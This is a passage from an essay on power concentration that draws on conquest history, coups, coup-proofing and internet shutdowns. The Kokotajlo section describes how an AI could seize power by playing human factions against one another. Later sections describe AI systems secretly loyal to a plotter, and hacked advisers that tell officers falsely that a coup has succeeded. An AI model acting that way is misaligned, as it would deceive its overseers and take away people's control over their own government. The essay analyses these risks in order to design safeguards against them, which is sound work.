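The Mapuche lived in scattered communities, each under its own head, and chose war leaders when they needed them. The Incas had tried to conquer them and failed. In 1550 Pedro de Valdivia, the Spanish governor of Chile, began founding towns in their territory south of the Biobío river. Three years later a Mapuche force killed him and all the men with him. Its leader, Lautaro, had worked as Valdivia's groom and knew how Spanish cavalry fought.

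The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and executed another leader, Caupolicán, the following year. Neither death ended the war, because the other communities did not depend on these men's orders. In 1598 the Mapuche, who had no state, killed a second governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola. He had earlier ended the last Inca state in one campaign by capturing Túpac Amaru. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River. They accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and independent Chile finally occupied the territory between 1861 and 1883.

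| People | Main campaign begins | Outsiders take control | Rule before the conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno of Hispaniola | 1494 | about 1504 | Several chiefdoms |
| Aztecs | 1519 | 1521 | One dominant city over subject kings |
| Maya of northern Yucatán | 1527 | about 1546 | More than a dozen provinces |
| Incas | 1532 | 1533 in Cusco, 1572 in Vilcabamba | One emperor |
| Mapuche | 1550 | 1883 | No common ruler |
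| Itza Maya of Petén | 1695 | 1697 | One leading kingdom among rivals |

Northern Yucatán fits the claim about central rule. The Montejo family needed about twenty years there, because an alliance with one Maya dynasty or a victory over another did not help them in the next province. Further south, in the Petén forest, the Itza Maya remained independent for 172 years after Cortés passed through in 1525, but forest, distance and the lack of gold protected them, and their political structure had little to do with it. The Itza had a king and an island capital, Nojpetén, which resembled a small Tenochtitlan. Once the Spaniards had cut a road from Yucatán and launched a warship on the lake, about a hundred soldiers took the island in a morning. Spain still gained only limited control, because many Maya abandoned their towns for the forest and some rebelled a few years later.

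The Taíno are a clear exception. They had several chiefs and no capital, yet they lost Hispaniola in about ten years. They had no refuge on the island beyond Spanish reach, and the Spaniards wanted its gold.

Of the similar explanations for the Mapuche case, poverty is the strongest. Distance from Spain doesn't explain it, because the Spaniards held Santiago, about 500 km north of the frontier, almost throughout. Thick forest and wet winters helped the defenders, but the mountains between Cajamarca and Cusco are at least as hard to cross, and a road ran through them. Southern Chile had some gold, which is partly why the Spaniards founded towns there, but nothing like the silver of Peru. A richer country might have attracted a larger army, although the Spanish crown was interested enough to pay for a permanent one on the frontier from the early seventeenth century.

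The Mapuche also became excellent riders within a few decades. Horses help explain how they held out for so long, but not how they defeated Valdivia, since they won that battle on foot. Epidemics killed many Mapuche too, in the 1550s and 1560s, but the Spaniards still failed to conquer them.

The closest comparison is with the Mapuche-speaking communities around Santiago. Their customs were similar, but the Spaniards subdued them much sooner. These communities had been under Inca rule for some decades, so they were already used to supplying labour to outsiders. This comparison is also imperfect, because their land was more open. The lack of a centre probably denied the Spaniards a quick victory and gave the Mapuche time to acquire horses and learn Spanish tactics. Their advantage shrank in the nineteenth century, when Chile could bring up troops by rail, direct them by telegraph and arm them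 with repeating rifles.

### What isolation had cost before 1492

The ocean kept Eurasian armies out of the Americas for thousands of years, but it also kept out Eurasian inventions. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) treats the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment, in which rising seas divided humanity into groups that lived on landmasses of very different sizes and had almost no contact until about 1500.

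In Kremer's model each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody in the region can then use the invention. Better technology feeds more people, so the population grows until living standards are back at subsistence. Together these assumptions give

growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. A larger population therefore grows faster, and its lead widens. Suppose two isolated landmasses begin equally crowded, but one is twice as large and so has twice as many people. By the time the population of the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one's has grown only about 1.8-fold.

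The ranking in 1500 roughly matches. By Kremer's figures, Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania was about as sparsely populated as Australia, and nobody was left on tiny Flinders Island. His figure of 14 million people for the Americas is low, but other estimates, which exceed 50 million, would raise the density to about 1.4 without changing the order. The greater weakness is the sample of only five landmasses. People reached the Americas much later than Eurasia and found fewer large animals to domesticate, as Diamond stresses, and either fact could have produced the same gap.

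Isolation may even cause a society to lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, using the case of Tasmania, which the sea cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people, about 4,000 when Europeans arrived, had once made bone tools and eaten fish, and had given up both thousands of years earlier. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better, and a large group produces more of these lucky exceptions. The average skill changes in each generation by

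−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. A skill survives only if this sum is zero or more. If α is eight times β, about 1,700 people are enough to maintain the skill. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

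Dwight Read (2006) replied that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky their food supply is than on how many people there are. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, added that people in small societies learn mostly from parents and relatives, so the assumption that everybody copies the best expert is doubtful. Tasmanians may have found better food than fish. In any case, Henrich's mechanism can explain little about the Aztecs and Incas, who numbered in the millions. Their isolation instead slowed their accumulation of technology, as in Kremer's model, and left them with no immunity to Eurasian diseases and no news of events elsewhere. Atahualpa seems to have known nothing of Moteuczoma's capture thirteen years earlier, whereas Pizarro could learn from it.

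### Small advantages and rapid takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this difference in experience mattered as much as weapons. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, he argues that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he discusses Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did.

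Kokotajlo argues that all three men succeeded even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and faced rivals on their own side. Their technology was better, but not enormously so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests.

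Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, puts more weight on alliances. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the attacker can start small. He adds that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Although he says the cases prove nothing about AI, he concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons, for example by advising one human faction against another until it held the real power.

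Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three histories. He points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that Cortés would still have been outnumbered if 90% of the population had died. His critics answer that a society that loses that many people may be unable to coordinate at all, and that Afonso captured ports rather than empires.

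Disease probably explains part of Cortés's success in Mexico, but not all of it. He seized Moteuczoma almost a year before smallpox reached the valley, so disease cannot explain his first success. But he had lost Tenochtitlan by the time the epidemic began, and he recovered while it was killing Aztec leaders. In Peru, an epidemic probably started the succession war that Pizarro exploited. The caveat about chaos therefore seems right for both conquests, and Kokotajlo should have kept it.

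It is also misleading to say that a small force conquered Mexico, because 99% of the besiegers were local. A coalition of Mexican states overthrew the strongest state among them, and the Spaniards became the dominant power afterwards. Like Hume's emperor, the conquerors depended on other people's obedience. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that they left local nobles and tribute systems in place for years because they could not yet govern without them.

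Kokotajlo accepts that allies were important and asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another and won. Part of the answer may be that only the Spaniards could cross the Atlantic. Ships kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder to Veracruz, while the Tlaxcaltecs had no way to reach Spain or hire help from its enemies.

He also believes that the conquistadors had few real failures, apart from some parties that found little and starved, but two expeditions to North America suggest otherwise. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, took more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539, and he and about half of them had died by the time the expedition ended in 1543. De Soto used Pizarro's method of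 hostage-taking on one chief after another, but each gave him food and porters only as far as the border of that chief's own territory.

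## Military coups: capitals, communications and the need for followers

Most people who seize a state by force already serve in its army, and they may need very few others to join them. Davidson and colleagues cite two African examples: 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Most of Ghana's thousands of other soldiers did nothing to stop it.

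### One centre to seize

Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968) describes a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. He drew his examples from more than 300 coup attempts in 70 countries since 1945 (Kirkus Reviews, *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak*). He thinks a coup is feasible only under certain conditions.

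- **Few people take part in politics.** This is usual in poor countries, where most people have little to do with the government and won't risk anything to defend it.
- **No foreign power controls the country.** In 1964 about 150 soldiers arrested the president of Gabon, and French troops put him back in office within two days.
- **Power lies in one political centre.** Where regions have governments, police and revenue of their own, plotters who take the capital hold only the capital.

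The last condition concerns how government is structured. An officer who occupied Washington would still face fifty state governors with their own police forces and budgets, whereas Dahomey had no second government that anyone could turn to.

### Backing the side that will win

Luttwak's conditions explain why the capital is worth taking, but not why the rest of the army lets a few men keep it. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers don't want to fight their own countrymen, and especially don't want to end up on the losing side, so each unit backs whichever side it expects the others to back.

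Suppose a colonel gains 2 points from staying loyal to a government he likes and loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side. If he thinks a coup has probability p of succeeding, he expects to lose 10(1 − p) points by joining it and 10p − 2 by staying loyal, so he does better by joining if p is above 60%. If the losers are likely to be shot, so that being on the losing side means losing 100 points, the threshold falls to 51%. His opinion of the government therefore has less effect on his choice when the penalty for losing is larger.

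A coup can therefore succeed even when most officers prefer the government. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Tom Davidson describes two stable situations. Before the coup, soldiers who hate the regime obey it because they expect their comrades to arrest anyone who doesn't. Afterwards, soldiers obey the new rulers for the same reason. The plotters have to shift everyone's expectations from the first situation to the second. They sometimes do this by gathering the senior commanders and announcing that all of them have already agreed to the coup, which becomes true if nobody in the room objects.

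A War on the Rocks reviewer of Singh's book compares this to the trick of winning over a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your supporters until he believes everyone will vote your way.

Radio and television stations are valuable because they can do the same for a whole army. A commander who hears the plotters broadcast their victory knows that the other commanders have heard it too, whereas one who gets a telephone call knows only that he has been called. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this point to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. The broadcast also shows that the plotters have taken a building the government would have wanted to defend. Their claim becomes even more believable if no one contradicts it over the next few hours.

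Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. *Coups and Regimes*, which uses another dataset, gives almost the same rate, with 245 successes in 491 attempts. In Singh's data, coups led by generals succeeded about two thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about 40%, and those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers less than a third. He attributes the difference to how each group can shape expectations. Generals can do so by calling meetings and issuing orders, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station first.

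Generals also have more troops, so force could explain the ranking just as well. The success rates also overstate the chances of a randomly chosen group of officers, because plotters usually act only when they think they will win. The best evidence for Singh's argument comes from extreme cases such as Ghana, where ten men took power, because superior force cannot explain their success.

An army may have hundreds of units with separate commanders, but their shared belief about who is winning has the same effect as the shared flaw in the example of the five control points.

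### Berlin, 1920

On 13 March 1920 some 5,000 men of the Ehrhardt Brigade, a volunteer unit that the German government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin under the command of General Walther von Lüttwitz. The night before, ministers had asked the army's leaders for protection, but nearly all had refused to let German troops fire on one another. The plotters took the capital that morning without a battle, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The government fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

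The trade unions and Social Democratic politicians called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people joined it. Trams stopped, electricity and gas failed, and there were no newspapers to print Kapp's proclamations. Senior officials in the ministries refused to work for him. The central bank would not pay out money without an authorised signature, and nobody with the authority would sign. Kapp gave up after four days and fled to Sweden.

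Kapp had captured what looked like the control point of the German state, but he could not direct anything from it. To govern, he also needed the bank, the ministries, the railways and the power stations, and occupying one of these did not make staff at the others more cooperative. The strike coordinated their refusal, just as a broadcast can coordinate an army.

The plot was also badly prepared, and many commanders were waiting to see who would win, so the strike may get more credit than it deserves. But it did give the commanders a reason to think Kapp would lose. Many of the strikers fared worse than most of the plotters. Workers in the Ruhr, some of them armed, kept fighting, and the army, which had not defended the republic against Kapp, killed more than a thousand of them.

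### Moscow, 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union on 19 August 1991 already led most of its coercive institutions. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, sent tanks into Moscow and took control of state television. By Singh's figures, this was the kind of coup most likely to succeed.

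But they left Boris Yeltsin free, although KGB commandos were near his house that morning. Voters had elected him president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, two months earlier. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and declared the coup illegal. The building's telephones still worked, so his staff could read his decrees to officials and journalists elsewhere. Foreign radio stations broadcast the decrees to Soviet listeners, and the main evening news on state television even showed Yeltsin on the tank.

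The plotters meanwhile held a televised press conference at which the hands of their acting president, Gennady Yanayev, visibly shook. People trying to guess which side would win could now compare two leaders, and Yanayev looked frightened. Officers of the KGB's special forces refused to storm the parliament, and on 21 August, after three civilians had died, the defence minister withdrew his troops.

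Luttwak's third condition no longer held in the Soviet Union. The republics had their own leaders, and Yeltsin, the one in Moscow, had an electoral mandate that the plotters lacked. But this protection was fragile because it depended on one man, whose house was known. If the commandos had arrested him at dawn, the telephones would have been of little use, because there would have been no statements from a leader to pass on.

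### Turkey, 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul and took the chief of the general staff hostage. Shortly after midnight, they made a presenter at the state broadcaster, TRT, read a statement saying the armed forces had taken over. Turkish generals had announced their successful 1980 coup through the same broadcaster.

In 2016, however, viewers could switch to other channels. Within minutes President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday at the coast, appeared on the private station CNN Türk by video call, on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera. He asked people to go out into the streets. Senior generals denied on other channels that the army supported the coup, and mosques repeated the president's appeal over their loudspeakers. Soldiers reached CNN Türk's studios only about three hours later.

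The coup collapsed by the following morning, after about 250 people other than the plotters had died. According to the Turkish military, 8,651 of its members had taken part, about 1.5% of the total. That was far more than the ten men who had been enough in Ghana, but the coup failed because the president could show everyone that he was alive, free and still in command. He was also lucky that the plotters, who had meant to begin at three in the morning, started early because the intelligence service had heard of their plan. The phone network also stayed up, which could not be relied on in a country whose rulers or plotters were able to shut it down.

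*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes how, after the coup failed, Erdoğan purged the armed forces and the public service, arrested political opponents and closed media organisations. The channels that had saved an elected government from a small group did not stop its leader from removing checks on himself.

### Dividing the armed forces

A ruler who doesn't want to depend on television can set up a second armed force to watch the first. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guarded against coups. They gave sensitive posts to people with special loyalties to them, such as relatives and members of the same sect, built parallel militaries, and created several internal security agencies. They also encouraged expertise in the regular army and paid all these organisations well.

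All three regimes had lasted for decades when Quinlivan wrote, but they are a weak test because he chose them for their survival. An American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi regime in 2003, and rebels overthrew the Syrian one in 2024. Neither regime fell to a coup, but their armies could not save them. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, examined authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and argued that rebellion becomes more likely when a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his best units away from the capital.

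Erica De Bruin tested the practice on a broader sample that included failures. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised, staffed and equipped each force. She uses the term "counterbalancing" for a ruler's use of forces outside the military chain of command, such as presidential guards or militarised police, against the army. She also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed.

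De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. The case studies suggest that this is mainly because members of the second force expect the new rulers to disband or demote it. They have a reason to fight even when the coup seems to be succeeding, since joining the winners, the safe choice in the colonel's calculation above, would not protect them. The difficulty of coordinating several forces in secret appeared to matter less.

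Counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, however, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. The army resents losing money and status to a rival. If a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, the annual risk of losing power is 2%. A new guard that lowers the success rate to 30% reduces that risk only if the annual chance of an attempt stays below 6.7%.

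*#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, points out that she could not rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already sense a coup coming. The kind of force seems to matter, since coup attempts were more common after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but not after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Her own cases fit this pattern only partly. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, one of the two rulers who lost power after creating a counterweight, had created a presidential guard.

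Counterbalancing also makes coups bloodier, because a force with a reason to resist may turn a quick seizure into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts the bloodless coup of 1963 in the Dominican Republic with the attempt of 1965, which escalated into civil war. Gutmann, an economist who has studied the causes of coups, is unconvinced that counterbalancing prevents them and would like to see whether De Bruin's result on coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a second force makes a coup harder to complete but increases resentment and possibly bloodshed. We can infer little from it about presidents who dismantle the checks on their own power, because De Bruin left such self-coups out of her study.

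### What remains when machines obey

The three failures depended on people not doing what the plotters needed. German bank officials withheld money, Soviet commandos stayed away from the parliament, and most Turkish generals stood by the president. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, plotters would not need their cooperation, whichever of the three routes to an AI-enabled coup they took. Davidson and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work. Kapp would then have had electricity, newspapers and a functioning treasury despite the strike.

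Free communications could also lose some of their value. In one of their scenarios, an army still consists of human soldiers, but most officers ask the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack the system and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. This would be the modern equivalent of taking the radio station, and it could be more persuasive because each officer would get the news from a system he trusts. It would work best if the officers knew that their colleagues used the same system. A second AI system from another company, or a president on television, could still contradict the false message.

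If robots replace the soldiers, the coordination game may disappear. Robots that are all loyal to one person would not need to guess which side will win. Robots that reliably obey the law would be better than human soldiers in one respect, since they would not join a coup for fear of being on the losing side. But plotters usually claim to be acting lawfully. In 1991 Yanayev claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the constitution made the vice-president his deputy. A law-abiding robot guarding the parliament would have had to decide whether Gorbachev, who was in Crimea, was really ill.

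Robots built to do nothing when they are unsure could let a coup succeed. When AXRP's interviewer suggested that a coup would be hard if AI systems were as diverse as people, Davidson replied that 10% of them would be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The German army defaulted to inaction in 1920 and left Berlin to 5,000 men. A general strike defeated that coup, but an automated economy would have no workers to strike.

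### Buying from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies obtain their autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of them for a coup. This imitates counterbalancing, and how well it works depends on what the loyal systems do.

Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the army and has an independent 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, and that all corrupt suppliers serve the same plotter. If the loyal systems stay passive, one corrupt supplier is enough for the coup, but if they resist, the plotter needs more than half of the suppliers.

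| Number of suppliers | Chance of a successful coup if loyal systems stay passive | Chance if loyal systems resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |

Without a readiness to resist, adding suppliers makes a coup much more likely because it gives a plotter more chances to find an opening. Adding them makes a coup much less likely when that readiness exists. The assumption that corrupt suppliers all serve one plotter is pessimistic, since two serving different plotters would get in each other's way.

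Members of a human counterweight force resist a coup because they would lose their posts under the new rulers. Robots don't have this motive, so they resist only if their designers trained them to. The company that made them has a reason to resist, because it could lose future contracts, but an army can't let the company direct the robots in a crisis, because that is the power it is trying to deny suppliers. Machines also don't resent a rival force, so one of the drawbacks De Bruin found should be smaller, although human officers may still object. Escalation remains a risk, because two fleets of robots that each identify the other as a threat to the constitution could start a civil war within minutes.

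The suppliers must also be independent. Davidson and colleagues point out that companies with different names may all use AI from a single project to design and run their weapons. The table's first row would then apply regardless of the number of companies. If one project is far ahead, contractors will want to use its models to stay competitive. An army that insists on diversity must accept some inferior weapons, which it is least likely to do under threat of war.

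### Splitting command and requiring signatures

Another proposal is that no one person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. One version keeps the present chain of command and puts each junior officer in charge of a small group of robots, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. This preserves Singh's coordination game, because a plotter must still persuade many officers that he will win.

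Dividing command of military robots among many officers would preserve less of the need for followers than it appears to on an organisation chart. A captain who once needed the consent of a hundred soldiers would need nobody's. If a hundred officers with a hundred robots each replaced 10,000 soldiers, the number of people who could refuse would fall by a factor of a hundred. The limit on each officer's robots would also have to be low. Sixty armed men deposed the president of Dahomey, so a single captain's robots might be enough in a capital where other units stay passive.

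The alternative is to let large groups of robots act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more approvals for larger changes in objectives and giving a court the power to veto unlawful orders. The closest historical parallel is the signature requirement that kept Kapp from getting money from the central bank. That requirement worked because the people who would have handed over the money enforced it. In an automated army, software would enforce the approval rules, so anyone able to change the software could remove them.

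Requiring more people to approve an order makes an army harder to misuse but easier to paralyse. If k of n people must approve, a plotter needs k of them to order an attack, but only n − k + 1 to stop the army from responding to an attack. With five approvers who must all agree, he has to win over all five to command the army, but he can paralyse it by kidnapping one. That may be all he needs if he has a small force of his own. If any three of the five can approve an order, he needs three for either purpose, which is a better design against a plotter with a private force. It also matters who appoints the approvers, because five officials whom the president can dismiss are effectively a single control point.

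Davidson and colleagues also want every autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on the AI's judgement. People could use it to shut down a rebellious army, much as Berlin's power workers cut off Kapp's electricity. It would also be a new control point, because a plotter who obtained the switch could turn off the loyal robots and leave his own running. Separate switches for each supplier's systems, held by different people, would limit the damage.

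Perhaps their most promising idea, which they call speculative, is a ban on using AI weapons against a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising, so a ruler who wanted to fire on a crowd would still need people willing to do it. Robots could act at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems, so loyal machines could still fight rebellious ones. Plotters would no doubt describe the crowd as foreign agents, and the rule would be worthless if the robots acted on that description. It would also do little to stop a leader who expanded his power through AI officials rather than weapons. But it would preserve people's ability to refuse to use force against their fellow citizens, and all three failed coups show the value of such refusal.

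Any of these arrangements would be easier to introduce before an army has many robots. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that dictators who divide their forces risk retaliation from the military and that their success depends on timing. If a government waits until one commander controls most of its autonomous weapons, that commander could use them to resist giving them up.

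## The internet: distributed design, national shutdowns and renewed concentration

Erdoğan could appear on television by video call in 2016 because the phone network was still running. Half a century earlier, Baran had worked on networks designed to survive a nuclear war. At the time, long-distance calls in the United States passed through a limited number of switching centres, so a few missiles might have left surviving commanders unable to reach one another.

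### How much redundancy a mesh needs

Baran imagined several hundred stations under attack and counted how many could still work together afterwards. Under his strict test, a station counted only if it had survived and could still reach the largest connected group of survivors, because he treated smaller groups as useless.

Baran's simulated network had 324 stations in a grid of 18 by 18. Connecting them all takes at least 323 links, and Baran called this minimum redundancy level one. Level three has three times as many links, about 970. If each station has a 50% chance of destruction, about half will be lost whatever the layout. Baran wanted to know how many of the survivors would also be cut off from the others. At level three almost none were, even under very heavy attack. He concluded that three or four times the minimum was enough and that further links added little. However, each network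 had a breaking point, beyond which it deteriorated quickly.

As long as the stations survived, links that were out of order half the time did little harm to the network, so the links could be built with cheap equipment.

An attacker might instead try to cut the network in two. Suppose 32 links cross the dividing line and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker aims nine weapons at each link, each link has a 0.5^9, or 1 in 512, chance of surviving, and the chance of cutting all 32 is (511/512)^32, or about 94%. This takes 288 weapons, and nearly half of the stations can still work together on each side of the cut.

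Spare links help only if the network can route messages over them. When Baran limited each pair of stations to three separate routes fixed in advance, the network lost far more of its ability to communicate, because destroying one station on a route broke it. His own design sent messages in blocks of a standard size, and each station used recent traffic to determine where to send a block next. The internet moves data in a similar way, although engineers built its predecessor, the ARPANET, mainly to share expensive computers.

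Baran designed his mesh network to withstand an attacker who wanted to silence it. Someone who wants to rule through a network would rather keep it running, and a mesh offers no protection against such a person if one owner controls all its stations.

### Whether the internet has hubs

Baran's grid gave every station about the same number of links. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied what happens when a few nodes have far more than the rest. They compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. They grew the other one node at a time and let each newcomer choose its links by this rule:

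chance of linking to node i = links of node i ÷ sum of all nodes' links

A node with 40 links attracts new nodes ten times as often as a node with four, so nodes that gain an early lead grow into hubs. The result is a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−γ. For the internet, Albert and colleagues took γ to be 2.48, which makes nodes with ten times as many links about 300 times rarer.

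They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones.

| Network | Random losses | Loss of the best-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | Paths lengthen steadily; breaks apart at 28% | Much the same |
| Scale-free model | No change in path length at 5%; shrinks slowly | Path length doubles at 5%; breaks apart at 18% |
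| Internet (6,209 networks) | No change in path length at 2.5% | Path length more than triples at 2.5%; breaks apart at about 3% |
| Part of the web (325,729 pages) | Little change in path length | Breaks apart at about 7% |

The nodes on this map of the internet are autonomous systems, which are networks each run by a single organisation, such as an internet provider or a university. Three per cent of the map's 6,209 nodes is fewer than 190.

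Doyle, Alderson and colleagues objected that the physical internet looks nothing like the scale-free model (*The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, 2005). A router can process only so much data per second, so the more links it has, the less each can carry. Engineers therefore put the routers with many slow links at the edge, near homes and offices, and join the core routers with a few very fast links. Abilene, an American academic network whose exact layout was public, had a sparse mesh of core routers in 11 cities and no hubs among them.

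Doyle and colleagues also built small model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links, arranged differently. The one that imitated Abilene could carry about 576 billion bits per second, and the one with central hubs about 5 billion. Removing the best-connected router from the Abilene-like network cut off only that router's local users. Even after substantial damage, this network outperformed the intact hub network.

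This objection is decisive for routers and cables but weaker for the internet figures in the table, which come from a map of organisations. A large provider may own thousands of routers in many cities. Bombs could hardly remove it from the network, but a government order or a decision by its owner could do so in an afternoon. Organisations are therefore the more important nodes when the concern is concentration of power.

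Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the shared rules by which computers communicate. The internet handles the loss of a component well, but it is vulnerable to one that keeps running and abuses those rules, as a computer worm does.

### Egypt, 2011

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws its routes, outside networks no longer have a path to it, even if its cables are intact.

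Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, about 3,500 Egyptian routes disappeared almost simultaneously. Cowie (2011), then chief technology officer of the routing-monitoring firm Renesys, reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* that everyone who depended on the four biggest providers was cut off from the outside world. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) later reconstructed the night from public data in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. According to a summary by the anti-censorship group Lantern, they found that the withdrawals began at 22:12 GMT and that only 176 routes were left by 23:30. In under 80 minutes, the government had cut off a country of 80 million people, 23 million of them internet users.

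The state needed no new technology to shut down the internet. All the undersea cables that served the country connected to the domestic network at one building, the Ramses Exchange, which belonged to the state telecommunications company, as Lantern also notes. The private providers were separate businesses and looked independent, but they needed the state's permission to operate, so one order was enough to shut them down.

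One provider, Noor, kept its 83 routes, which served the stock exchange and two banks among others, until the evening of 31 January. The main providers came back online on the morning of 2 February, almost five and a half days after the shutdown began.

The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt kept working throughout the shutdown. Losing Egypt's networks hardly affected the rest of the internet, as Baran would have hoped, but that did not help the Egyptians who had been cut off.

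The shutdown did not help Mubarak much either. The protests grew, and Dainotti and colleagues think the shutdown may even have brought more people onto the streets. Like Kapp in Berlin, Mubarak could stop things from working but could not make people obey, and he resigned on 11 February.

### How many providers a government has to call

In late 2012, after Syria had also gone offline, Cowie counted the companies in each country that connected directly to a foreign provider. He described the count as a first approximation of how many phone calls, legal orders or attacks it would take to disconnect the country. Gizmodo republished the result in *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*

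| Companies at the border | Risk of disconnection | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 | Syria, Libya, Myanmar |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant | 72 | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan |
| 10 to about 40 | Low | 58 | Afghanistan, China, India |
| More than 40 | Very low | 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

About 60% of the countries were in the two riskiest groups. Cowie warned that with fewer than ten companies, the count becomes misleading, because several providers may rent capacity on the same cable.

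Afghanistan shows another weakness of the count. Cowie wrote that the government in Kabul was "powerless to turn off the national Internet", because the country was connected by various satellite companies and by cables through three neighbouring states. In September 2025 the Taliban, who had taken power four years earlier, turned it off for about two days. The many foreign connections had protected Afghans only while the government was too weak to make every company in the country obey it. Tanzania's government also cut off most access for about five days around the election of October 2025.

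### Iran, 2026

Iran's government began a far longer shutdown in January 2026, during nationwide protests, and tightened it after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, gives its length as 2,093 hours, or 87 days, which must count only from the attacks. Even that partial count is 16 times the length of Egypt's shutdown. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) that most of Iran's roughly 90 million people had no access to the global internet for most of 2026 up to late May.

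Iran could sustain its shutdown for longer because its method was more selective. When a government withdraws routes, it cuts off its supporters as well as its opponents, and the withdrawal is visible from abroad. With packet filtering, the routes stay in place but equipment inside the country discards most of the traffic. Dainotti and colleagues found signs that Libya tried this in 2011 before it withdrew its routes. Iran had also spent more than a decade building a domestic network on which banks and local apps could work without foreign connections. Officials reserved full access for members of the elite, and at times other residents of Tehran paid $7.50 per gigabyte, about a hundred times the normal price.

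The shutdown was still expensive. A representative of Iran's chamber of commerce put the direct losses at $30–40 million a day, or about $3 billion over 87 days, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Dovhaniuk puts the loss at more than $6 million a day, so neither figure is firm.

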